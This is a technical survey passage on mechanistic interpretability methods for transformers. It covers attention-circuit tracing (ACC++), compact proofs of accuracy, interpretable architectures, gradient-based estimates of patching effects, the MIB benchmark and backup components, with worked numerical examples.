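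The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of tokens available and k lies between 1.5 and 2.5. A lower k produces a larger graph. With 15 tokens and k = 2.5, the weight has to fall below 17%, whereas each token would get about 7% if the head attended to all of them equally. Franco and colleagues chose this range for k because the distribution of attention weights bends there, and they describe the rule as a heuristic.

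ACC++ builds a circuit for a prompt by starting from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It explains where the attention heads among them attended, then continues upstream from the components it finds. When it reaches an MLP layer, it does not trace what caused that layer to write its signal.

### What the graphs contain

The change from ACC to ACC++ made the graphs much smaller. These are the averages for the indirect object task:

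| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Removing the signals in the smaller graphs still pushes each attention weight below the threshold, so many of the components ACC included were not needed to explain the attention decisions it traced.

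Franco and colleagues also compared their circuits with reference circuits from earlier studies. They report high overlap, with precision and recall similar to ACC's and broadly in line with those of patching-based methods. The overlap is evidence that ACC++ finds many of the same components, but it does not validate the individual signals, because the reference circuits list components and connections without the directions they use.

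A language model wrote a short description of each signal, based on pairs of tokens from ordinary text on which the signal was strong. A signal counted as interpretable if a model acting as judge accepted its description reliably more often for those pairs than for random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is fairly low, because the difference can be small as long as it is reliable. The judge's median accuracy ranged from 60% to 70% across the three models, compared with 76% for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier study.

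Tracing each prompt separately showed that the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Averaging over prompts would hide this difference. When the correct name came second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as representing the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover head 9.9 then attended to that name. When the correct name came first, 9.9 relied on more general signals about parallel structure. A list of important heads would include 9.9 in both cases but wouldn't show that it found the name in different ways.

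### Whether ACC++ avoids interventions

Franco and colleagues describe ACC++ as needing one forward pass and no patching. This is accurate about the computation required, but the causal claim comes from altering a head's input and recomputing its attention. By the definition used here, this is an intervention on one known function. Removing a candidate requires a subtraction and a new softmax over perhaps 15 numbers, whereas patching reruns every later layer.

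The calculation establishes that the head's attention weight on the token would have been below the threshold if the head had read the destination's stream without the chosen signals, with the source tokens unchanged. This counterfactual is exact, and confirming it requires rerunning the model only to check the effect of freezing the normalisation. The set of signals may not be the smallest possible, because the procedure removes candidates greedily, in an order fixed at the start.

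ACC++ measures an upstream component's direct effect on a head's attention, with everything between the two held fixed, so it also does not show what would happen if someone ablated the component. Suppose component A writes a signal that a head reads, and a component between them writes the same signal whenever A does not. Subtracting A's signal from the head's input lowers the attention weight, but ablating A in the running model might leave the weight unchanged.

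A change in attention need not change the model's answer either, because the head may copy nothing relevant from the token, or a later head may copy the same information. To test for an effect on the answer, Franco and colleagues had to intervene in the running model. Removing or strengthening subsets of the signals changed performance on the indirect object task far more than doing the same to random signals, while the residual stream barely changed (cosine similarity close to 0.99). So at least some of the signals affect the output on this task.

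Kamath and colleagues found something similar with "Aunt Sally". When they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the relevant heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic names instead. But they had to remove it from the input to roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads compensate when one stops attending. Analyzing each head's score on the original run would not reveal this compensation.

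### Reading a small model for every input

An ACC++ graph covers only one prompt. In transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, multiplying out each head's matrices, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021, can yield claims about all prompts.

In a model with one attention-only layer, the logits are the sum of a direct path from the current token and a contribution from each head. Two tables describe a head, apart from the effects of position. One lists how strongly each token in the vocabulary attends to every other token, and the other lists how attending to a given token changes each logit.

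The tables can predict mistakes that no one has seen the model make. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". The head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in", because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on which word it attends from.

With a second layer, attention depends on what the first layer's heads wrote, so two tables per head are no longer enough. Adding an MLP layer also makes the analysis harder, because its nonlinear function means we can't just multiply matrices.

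### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of reading to prove guarantees about model performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check every one. On average, the models got 99.92% of them right.

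The weights suggest that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The part of the query-key calculation that depends on the numbers is nearly a single term, because its largest singular value is about 620 times the next. The values along its source direction rise steadily with the size of the number, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

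A compact proof uses such an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. It consists of a procedure that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the procedure on a particular model then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model.

One of the proofs relies on the head's output being a weighted average over tokens. Gross and colleagues show that if the model is correct on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be correct on sequences that mix them. To certify (12, 40, 7, 30), it is enough to check sequences such as (12, 40, 12, 30) and (7, 40, 7, 30), which have the same largest and last numbers. They call this the cubic proof because the amount of checking grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead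 of its fourth power or worse.

Shorter proofs consider parts of the model separately and assume the worst about how they combine. This table gives the average guarantee over the 151 models and the approximate number of arithmetic operations:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
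| Sub-cubic, without a refinement for combining parts | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the direct path | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last guarantee is useless, even though the model is just as accurate as before.

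Shorter proofs become looser when they take the worst case of each part of a model separately. Suppose one part contributes y to the margin of the right answer and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that treats them separately gets a worst case of 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can guarantee only −10. The refinement in the table reduces this kind of loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the worst cases.

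Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation. We have to assume the unexplained parts of a model take whatever values do the most damage, whereas an ordinary ablation sets them to zeros or averages. An explanation that passes an ordinary ablation test may therefore give a poor bound.

### What a proof adds to a sample

Patching tests only the prompts someone chooses. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Even if we patch every prompt in the sample, we can extend the results to other prompts only by assuming that those behave similarly. A proof doesn't require this assumption because it covers whole groups of inputs, including any that nobody has tried.

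A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on up to 4.69% of inputs. To rule out a rare failure, a proof would have to cover every input on which the failure could occur. The guarantee also depends on precise definitions of the inputs and of a correct answer. These are easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but much harder for honesty in a chatbot.

A bound on accuracy concerns a model's outputs and does not by itself identify what any component does. It supports an explanation indirectly, because a proof that relies on a poor explanation usually gives a weak bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it. In proofs that approximate the query-key calculation by a single term, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models where the approximation was closer. For one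 family of proofs, differences in the approximation's quality accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

### Why the proofs have stayed small

In these models, a single term closely approximates the combined query-key calculation and each of the matrices that make it up. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up, in which case a short proof can't rule out that they do.

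This gets worse in deeper models. If each layer can at most triple an existing error, an error of 0.001 after the first layer could be as large as 177 after the twelfth. A proof has to allow for that even if the error never grows in practice.

Someone also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The proof tracks the reconstruction error from layer to layer, adding the error from several features affecting the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model.

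*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves narrower claims, using neural network verification software to find circuits with guarantees. One guarantee is that the circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Another is that the agreement holds when the activations outside the circuit take any value in a continuous range. The second guarantee covers infinitely many patches without the need to run them, but only within the specified range.

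### Architectures that are easier to read

Another way to make weights more informative is to change the model. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study MLP layers in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU. The layer's output in any chosen direction is then

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …,

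where the vectors qᵢ are the eigenvectors of a matrix Q that depends only on the weights. For example, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ also computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². This equation holds for every input and has no terms that mix different eigenvectors, so we can read off the exact effect of changing the input along one of them.

Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors derived from a model's weights to solve a puzzle in which researchers had to work out how an image classifier assigned its labels. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint, but the weights of a bilinear version of the classifier were enough. One eigenvector had a much larger eigenvalue than the rest, and it computed the rule, which was similarity to a particular image of a "1" or to its negative. In a language model, they also found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not",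 but for this they needed features from sparse autoencoders as well as the weights.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the MLP layers in current language models, so using them may sacrifice little performance. But the simple formula covers only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree four, and twelve compute one of degree 4,096, not counting attention.

Researchers can also force most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with similar training loss. If every weight on the paths from one component to another is zero, reading the weights is enough to prove that the first has no direct effect on the second for any input.

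The remaining weights are harder to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short rule describing when each one matters. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for those places. A rule passed if it covered no more than half of the text, if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and if restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

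On new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lacked a reliable rule, and finding the rules required ablating each weight and rerunning the model.

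## Gradient estimates of patching effects

Many claims researchers want to make about large models concern total effects, which neither a direct attribution nor one layer's weights can measure. Gradients can estimate these effects because they account for every later layer, and they take little compute to calculate.

### Replacing the model with its tangent

Let F(a) be the logit difference on the destination prompt when one component has activation a and all later layers respond as normal. The component's activation is a on the destination prompt and a′ on the source prompt. Patching measures F(a′) − F(a), which takes a new run. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces F with its tangent at a:

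F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇F(a).

The gradient ∇F(a) lists how fast the logit difference changes with each entry of a. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced and named the estimate based on this gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each component, because backpropagation computes the gradients for early layers from those for later ones. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

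Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting a backward pass as two, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

The estimates can also be added within a layer. A head's attribution is the sum of its attributions at each position, and an attention layer's is the sum over its heads. Attributions for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because the estimate for an early head already includes its influence through later ones.

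### Where the slope misleads

Suppose the output is σ(x), the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the input x is 6, the output is 0.998. Removing the input (setting x to 0) lowers the output to 0.5, so the true effect is a fall of 0.498. The gradient estimate multiplies the slope at 6, which is 0.0025, by the change of 6 to get a fall of 0.015. This is more than 30 times too small because the curve is almost flat at 6 and falls mostly near 0.

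In the other direction, from 0 to 6, the slope at the starting point is 0.25, so the estimate is 1.5, about three times the true effect. Swapping the source and destination prompts can therefore turn a severe underestimate into an overestimate.

Attention weights saturate in the same way. In the earlier example of a head that put 98% of its attention on "Mary", removing component A lowered the weight by 48 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a fall of 7. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the score is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, regardless of how much the activation matters.

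A poorly chosen output measure can make every gradient estimate zero. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence, which is zero when the patched model's output distribution matches the original's and positive otherwise. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the unpatched run is then a minimum, so the gradients there are all zero. The logit difference avoids this problem.

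On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that gradient estimates agreed well with patching for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear estimate is most accurate for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. The first MLP layer in this model acts as an extension of the token's embedding, so patching it amounts to swapping one word for another, and there may be no meaningful halfway point between two words. Nanda recommends using the estimates to generate hypotheses and then checking them by patching.

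Syed and colleagues ran an early check of gradient estimates for edges, the connections between components. Patching an edge changes what one later component receives from an earlier one, without changing what other components receive from it. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (a correlation of about 0.52) and were about twice as large on average.

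Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates recovered the circuits people had found by hand better than an automated search based on patching. Inaccurate estimates can still produce a useful shortlist if the edges that matter tend to get large scores.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients repairs the sigmoid example by using the slope along the whole path from a to a′ instead of the slope at a alone:

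F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇F(a + t(a′ − a)) dt.

This is an equality, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, one averages the slope at a few points. For the sigmoid, the slopes at 0.6, 1.8, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.4 average 0.083, and multiplying by 6 gives 0.498, which is correct to three decimal places. With so few points, the choice of points matters, and using 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 instead gives 0.349.

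For a single component, integrated gradients with five points along the path takes five forward and five backward passes to estimate F(a′) − F(a), while a patched run measures it exactly with one forward pass. Integrated gradients saves computation only if many components share the same path.

Integrated gradients measures a different quantity when components share a path. Suppose the output is h₁ × h₂, both components are 1, and the patch would set either of them to 0. Patching either one alone lowers the output by 1. If both move from 1 to 0 together, the slope for h₁ is the current value of h₂, which averages ½ along the path, so integrated gradients assigns ½ to each component. These credits add up to the effect of patching both, but each is half the effect of patching that component alone. The plain gradient at the starting point gives 1 for each, which is exactly right in this case.

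Researchers use two versions for edges. The first blends the token vectors of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend, averages each component's gradient across the blends, and multiplies that average by the component's total change in activation. With five blends, it takes about five times as much compute as attribution patching. The second blends the activations of one layer at a time, so its compute also grows with the number of layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the first version only approximates the integral, because an activation may not change at a steady rate even when the input does.

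Both versions overwrite activations with values that neither prompt produces, so they still intervene on the model by the definition used here. They use a few interventions shared by all components instead of one per component.

### Estimating the error from the curvature

A second-order term can reveal errors without leaving the original run. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the change in activation as δ = a′ − a and split the error of the estimate into

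½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at a. One extra backward pass gives Hδ, and so the first term. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the gradient estimate gives a reliability score. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 or above means that the error could be as large as the estimate.

For the sigmoid at 6, the second-order term is 0.044 and the gradient estimate is 0.015, so the score is 3. The score correctly indicates that the gradient estimate is unreliable, but adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.059, while the true effect is 0.498. Zhang and Wang therefore also split a large patch into smaller steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. Using five steps gives an estimate of 0.488 in this example, but requires running the model from intermediate activations.

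The experiments covered models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The relevant curvature came mostly from how later layers responded, not from the component being patched. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version cut the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients at this scale takes about 25 days on one processor for each task.

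No correction based on derivatives at one point can work in every case. A ReLU neuron with an input of −1 has zero slope and zero curvature, so its derivatives there can't be used to predict that a patch raising the input to 3 would raise the output by 3. The weights determine this effect, but it can't be calculated from a single run's gradients alone.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposes another way to reduce the errors, which is to patch a small sample of components and use the errors found there to adjust the estimates for the rest. Many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so adding the median error to every unmeasured estimate cut the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to patch the components with the largest estimates.

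The gain was larger for a component's average effect over many prompts, because the gradient estimate for each component tends to err in the same direction each time. Corrections learned from one set of factual prompts reduced the error on new prompts by 75% to 79%, without any patching on the new prompts. This suggests that researchers could compromise by patching a sample of prompts and using corrected gradient estimates for the rest.

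### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which requires as much compute as attribution patching. It multiplies the difference in activations by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs one layer at a time.

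The coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats normalisation denominators as constants, as attribution graphs do, and can treat attention weights the same way. The pass applies the frozen-gate rule described earlier to activation functions. For GELU, the gate is the factor Φ(x), between 0 and 1, that multiplies the input x.

For a GELU neuron with an input of −0.75, the output is −0.170 and the slope is almost zero (0.001). Setting the input to 0 raises the output to 0, but the gradient predicts almost no change. RelP instead uses Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 as the slope and predicts a change of 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.170. This is exact because RelP in effect follows a straight line from the neuron's current state to the origin, where GELU is also zero. If the patch raises the input to 1 instead, the true change is 1.01 and RelP predicts 0.40, which is closer than the gradient's estimate but still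 far off.

Many recent models also have MLP layers that multiply two signals together, which requires another rule. If the signals are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts, without freezing attention weights. The table gives correlations with the patching results for five of their eight models. In each pair of correlations, attribution patching is on the left and RelP is on the right.

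| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The largest improvement was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation, so part of the gap may come from bad estimates for one or two layers, such as the first MLP layer, which Nanda had already found troublesome. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

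On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's correlation with patching effects is 0.622, which means it accounts for only about 39% of their variation. The results come from one task, so they don't show whether the model's size or something else about it explains the low correlation.

The accuracy of plain attribution patching also varies a lot between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with measured patching effects in two models that turn images and written instructions into actions. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for directional perturbations than for any other type of change, but the measured effect was negative. Agreement between the two methods in one model is therefore weak evidence that they will agree in another.

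Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual MLP neurons, this time also freezing attention weights, to find the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly when all other neurons were set to their averages. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting they tried, using one backward pass instead of ten.

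### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

One test of a method is whether it agrees with patching on single components. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), instead tests whether the components a method ranks highly can do the task together.

The benchmark has four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed contrasting prompt. To score a method on a task, Mueller and colleagues

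1. use the method to score every edge in the model,
2. build a circuit from a fixed share of the edges, favouring those with high scores,
3. overwrite all the other edges with their values from the contrasting prompt, and
4. repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

A circuit's faithfulness is

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)],

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means overwriting every edge. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and the circuit 2, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1 as the circuit grows from none of the edges to all of them. A perfect method would score 0. A circuit with f = 1.25 counts as just as far from the model as one with f = 0.75.

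Another measure on the benchmark, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under f itself, so it rewards circuits that do the task better than the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance for explaining everything the model does on a task, including the parts that work against the right answer. These are the distances for indirect object identification, with one multiple-choice result for comparison:

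| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
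| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.36 |

Information flow routes, which rate a vector by how close it is to the sum it feeds, scored between 0.42 and 0.83 on the indirect object task. On Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 they did worse than random edges. The version of integrated gradients that blends inputs scored between 0.01 and 0.04.

The test favours methods that use the contrasting prompt, because it overwrites edges with values from that prompt. When Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching with average activations instead of contrasting ones, its distance on GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Information flow routes do not use the contrasting prompt, so their poor results partly reflect a mismatch between what they measure and what the benchmark tests.

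A model trained to contain a known circuit gives a fairer comparison. Each method is scored by the chance that it ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. Information flow routes scored 0.71, close to attribution patching at 0.73, and the better version of integrated gradients scored 0.81.

The distance also gives small circuits very little weight. Circuits with at most 1% of the edges cover 1% of the area. A method whose circuits failed completely up to that size and were perfect from 2% onwards would still score below 0.02. So we can't tell from scores of 0.01 and 0.03 which method is better at finding the small circuits that people can study.

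Averaging slopes can give worse results. On the harder ARC questions, attribution patching scored 0.18 for Llama-3.1, while the two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.22 and 0.37 (lower is better).

### Why exact patching does not always win

Exact edge patching measures the effect of a single edge directly, so an estimate of that effect can't be more accurate. Yet exact patching scored worse than an approximation to it on Qwen-2.5 (0.49 against 0.15), and on the model with a known circuit it scored 0.28, well below guessing.

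Sample size may be part of the explanation. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and exact patching requires a separate run for each edge on every pair of prompts. Mueller and colleagues therefore used fewer examples for exact patching than for the other methods.

They also suggest a deeper reason, which is that patching scores edges one at a time, while a circuit is the result of overwriting thousands of them at once. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, overwriting one has no effect, so exact patching gives both a score of zero. A circuit that leaves out both will fail. Nanda noticed that gradients can accidentally do better here. When a spare head would make up for a full patch, the gradient estimate often still gives that head a large score, which marks it as worth investigating.

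This explanation is incomplete, because a method that learns which edges to keep while ablating many at once did not come first either. It scored 0.03 for both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 on the indirect object task, and 0.20 for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The benchmark results are good evidence that gradients choose useful sets of edges, but they are no evidence that gradients estimate the effects of those edges accurately.

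### Later results on the benchmark

Arora and colleagues added RelP to the comparison for Llama-3.1. Its distances were 0.01 for indirect objects, 0.00 for arithmetic, 0.11 for multiple choice and 0.15 on both sets of ARC questions. Their average of 0.08 matches attribution patching and is slightly better than the 0.10 for integrated gradients with blended inputs. RelP's large advantage in estimating single effects for MLP layers therefore did little to improve the circuits, at least for this model.

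For a competition on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from three gradient methods with those from edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges by running the model with some of them partly replaced. On the hidden test set, this raised the average performance ratio from 1.59 for integrated gradients to 1.83, but the average distance stayed at 0.03. The largest gain thus came from adding a method that intervenes on the model. They also tried information flow routes but left them out because the results were clearly weaker.

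### Checking every connection in a fly model

In most networks nobody knows the true effect of every connection, so researchers can check attributions only on a sample. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, October 2026) avoided this problem by using a model small enough to test in full. The model, flyvis, simulates the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Its wiring follows a map of real neurons, and it has 604 types of connection between cell types.

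Dhawan replaced the signal of each of the model's 604 connections, one at a time, in ten trained versions of the model, and measured how much two responses to moving stripes changed. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal on other films, or its signal on a contrasting film. Attribution patching can estimate the effect of any of these replacements if the researcher multiplies the slope of the response by the change that the replacement makes to the signal.

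The next table shows how well the estimates agreed with the true effects. The rank correlations cover all 604 connections for the two responses, and the last column counts how many of the 20 most important connections were also in the estimate's top 20.

| Estimate built for | True effect measured with | Rank correlation | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900, 0.886 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Average signal | 0.190, 0.062 | 9.7 |
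| Average signal | Average signal | 0.884, 0.860 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Contrasting film | 0.279, −0.033 | 9.6 |
| Contrasting film | Contrasting film | 0.813, 0.762 | 11.4 |

An estimate of the effect of removing a connection gives almost no information about the effect of setting its signal to the average. Suppose a connection carries a signal of 10 during the film and 9 on average, and each unit of signal adds 2 to the response. Removing the connection, which sets its signal to zero, lowers the response by 20, but setting the signal to its average lowers the response by only 2. Another connection whose signal swings between 0 and 10 could have the same effect when removed and a far larger one when set to its average.

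The mismatched estimates were still useful for finding important connections. Zero-based estimates ranked a connection in the true top 20 above one outside it at least 93% of the time, whichever replacement was used to measure the true effects. Dhawan concludes that the rankings are reliable under any of these replacements, but the effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention the estimate was built for.

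Integrated gradients did worse than the simple slope even when it matched the replacement, with rank correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the average signal. Dhawan's version moves all 604 connections along the path together, whereas the true effects come from replacing one at a time. Dhawan's version therefore divides a joint effect among the connections, as in the h₁ × h₂ example, instead of measuring each connection's own effect.

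Flyvis is very different from a language model, with recurrent connections, no attention, and only 734 trained parameters in the network itself. But the dependence on the replacement should apply to transformers too, because the formula for attribution patching includes the change in activation.

Dhawan also tested whether the most important connections alone could produce the behaviour. A set passed if the model could still judge the direction and approximate strength of motion in six of eight films with all other connections set to zero. Dhawan needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to pass when adding them in order of their true individual effects, but all 604 when adding them in order of their attribution patching scores.

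## Total effects, necessity and backup components

Gradients describe how a model responds to small changes around the activations it had. If removing a component would switch on another one that was inactive, the original run's activations and gradients may not show this. To establish that a component is necessary, or how much the answer would change without it, a researcher generally has to remove it and rerun the part of the model after it.

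### A component with a backup

Suppose a component has activation h, and the model computes

output = 2h + 2·max(0, 1 − h).

The first term is the component's own contribution. The second comes from a backup that reads h and is active only when h is below 1. When h = 1, the component contributes 2 and the backup contributes nothing, so the direct effect of h is 2. If we set h to 0, the backup contributes 2, so the output stays at 2. The component therefore has a total effect of zero and is not necessary for this output.

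A record of the original run contains a contribution of 2, a contribution of 0 and an output of 2. A model with no backup would produce the same record, but its output would fall to 0 without the component. Gradients don't reliably help either. At h = 1.5 the output is 3 and its slope is 2, so a gradient estimate predicts that removing the component would lower the output by 3, when it would fall by only 1.

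Here we can find the total effect by hand because the formula is short. For an attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the formula consists of the MLP in layer 9 and all of layers 10 and 11. For a head in the last layer, it consists of only one MLP and the final normalisation, so recalculating it takes much less computation.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads when they ablated all the name mover heads at once. The name mover heads had the largest direct effects on the correct name, yet removing them lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads started writing the name in their place.

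Eight of these heads were labelled backup name movers, but only four of them closely resembled name movers before the ablation. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Observing only the intact model would have given little reason to identify these other four as replacements.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation for backup components. Wang and colleagues suspected that it was responsible, since this training technique switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout.

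### How much later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the total effect of replacing that layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since this ablation removes the layer's contribution and can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

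Later layers partly compensated for the ablation in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. If compensation were this regular everywhere, we could estimate total effects by scaling down direct effects.

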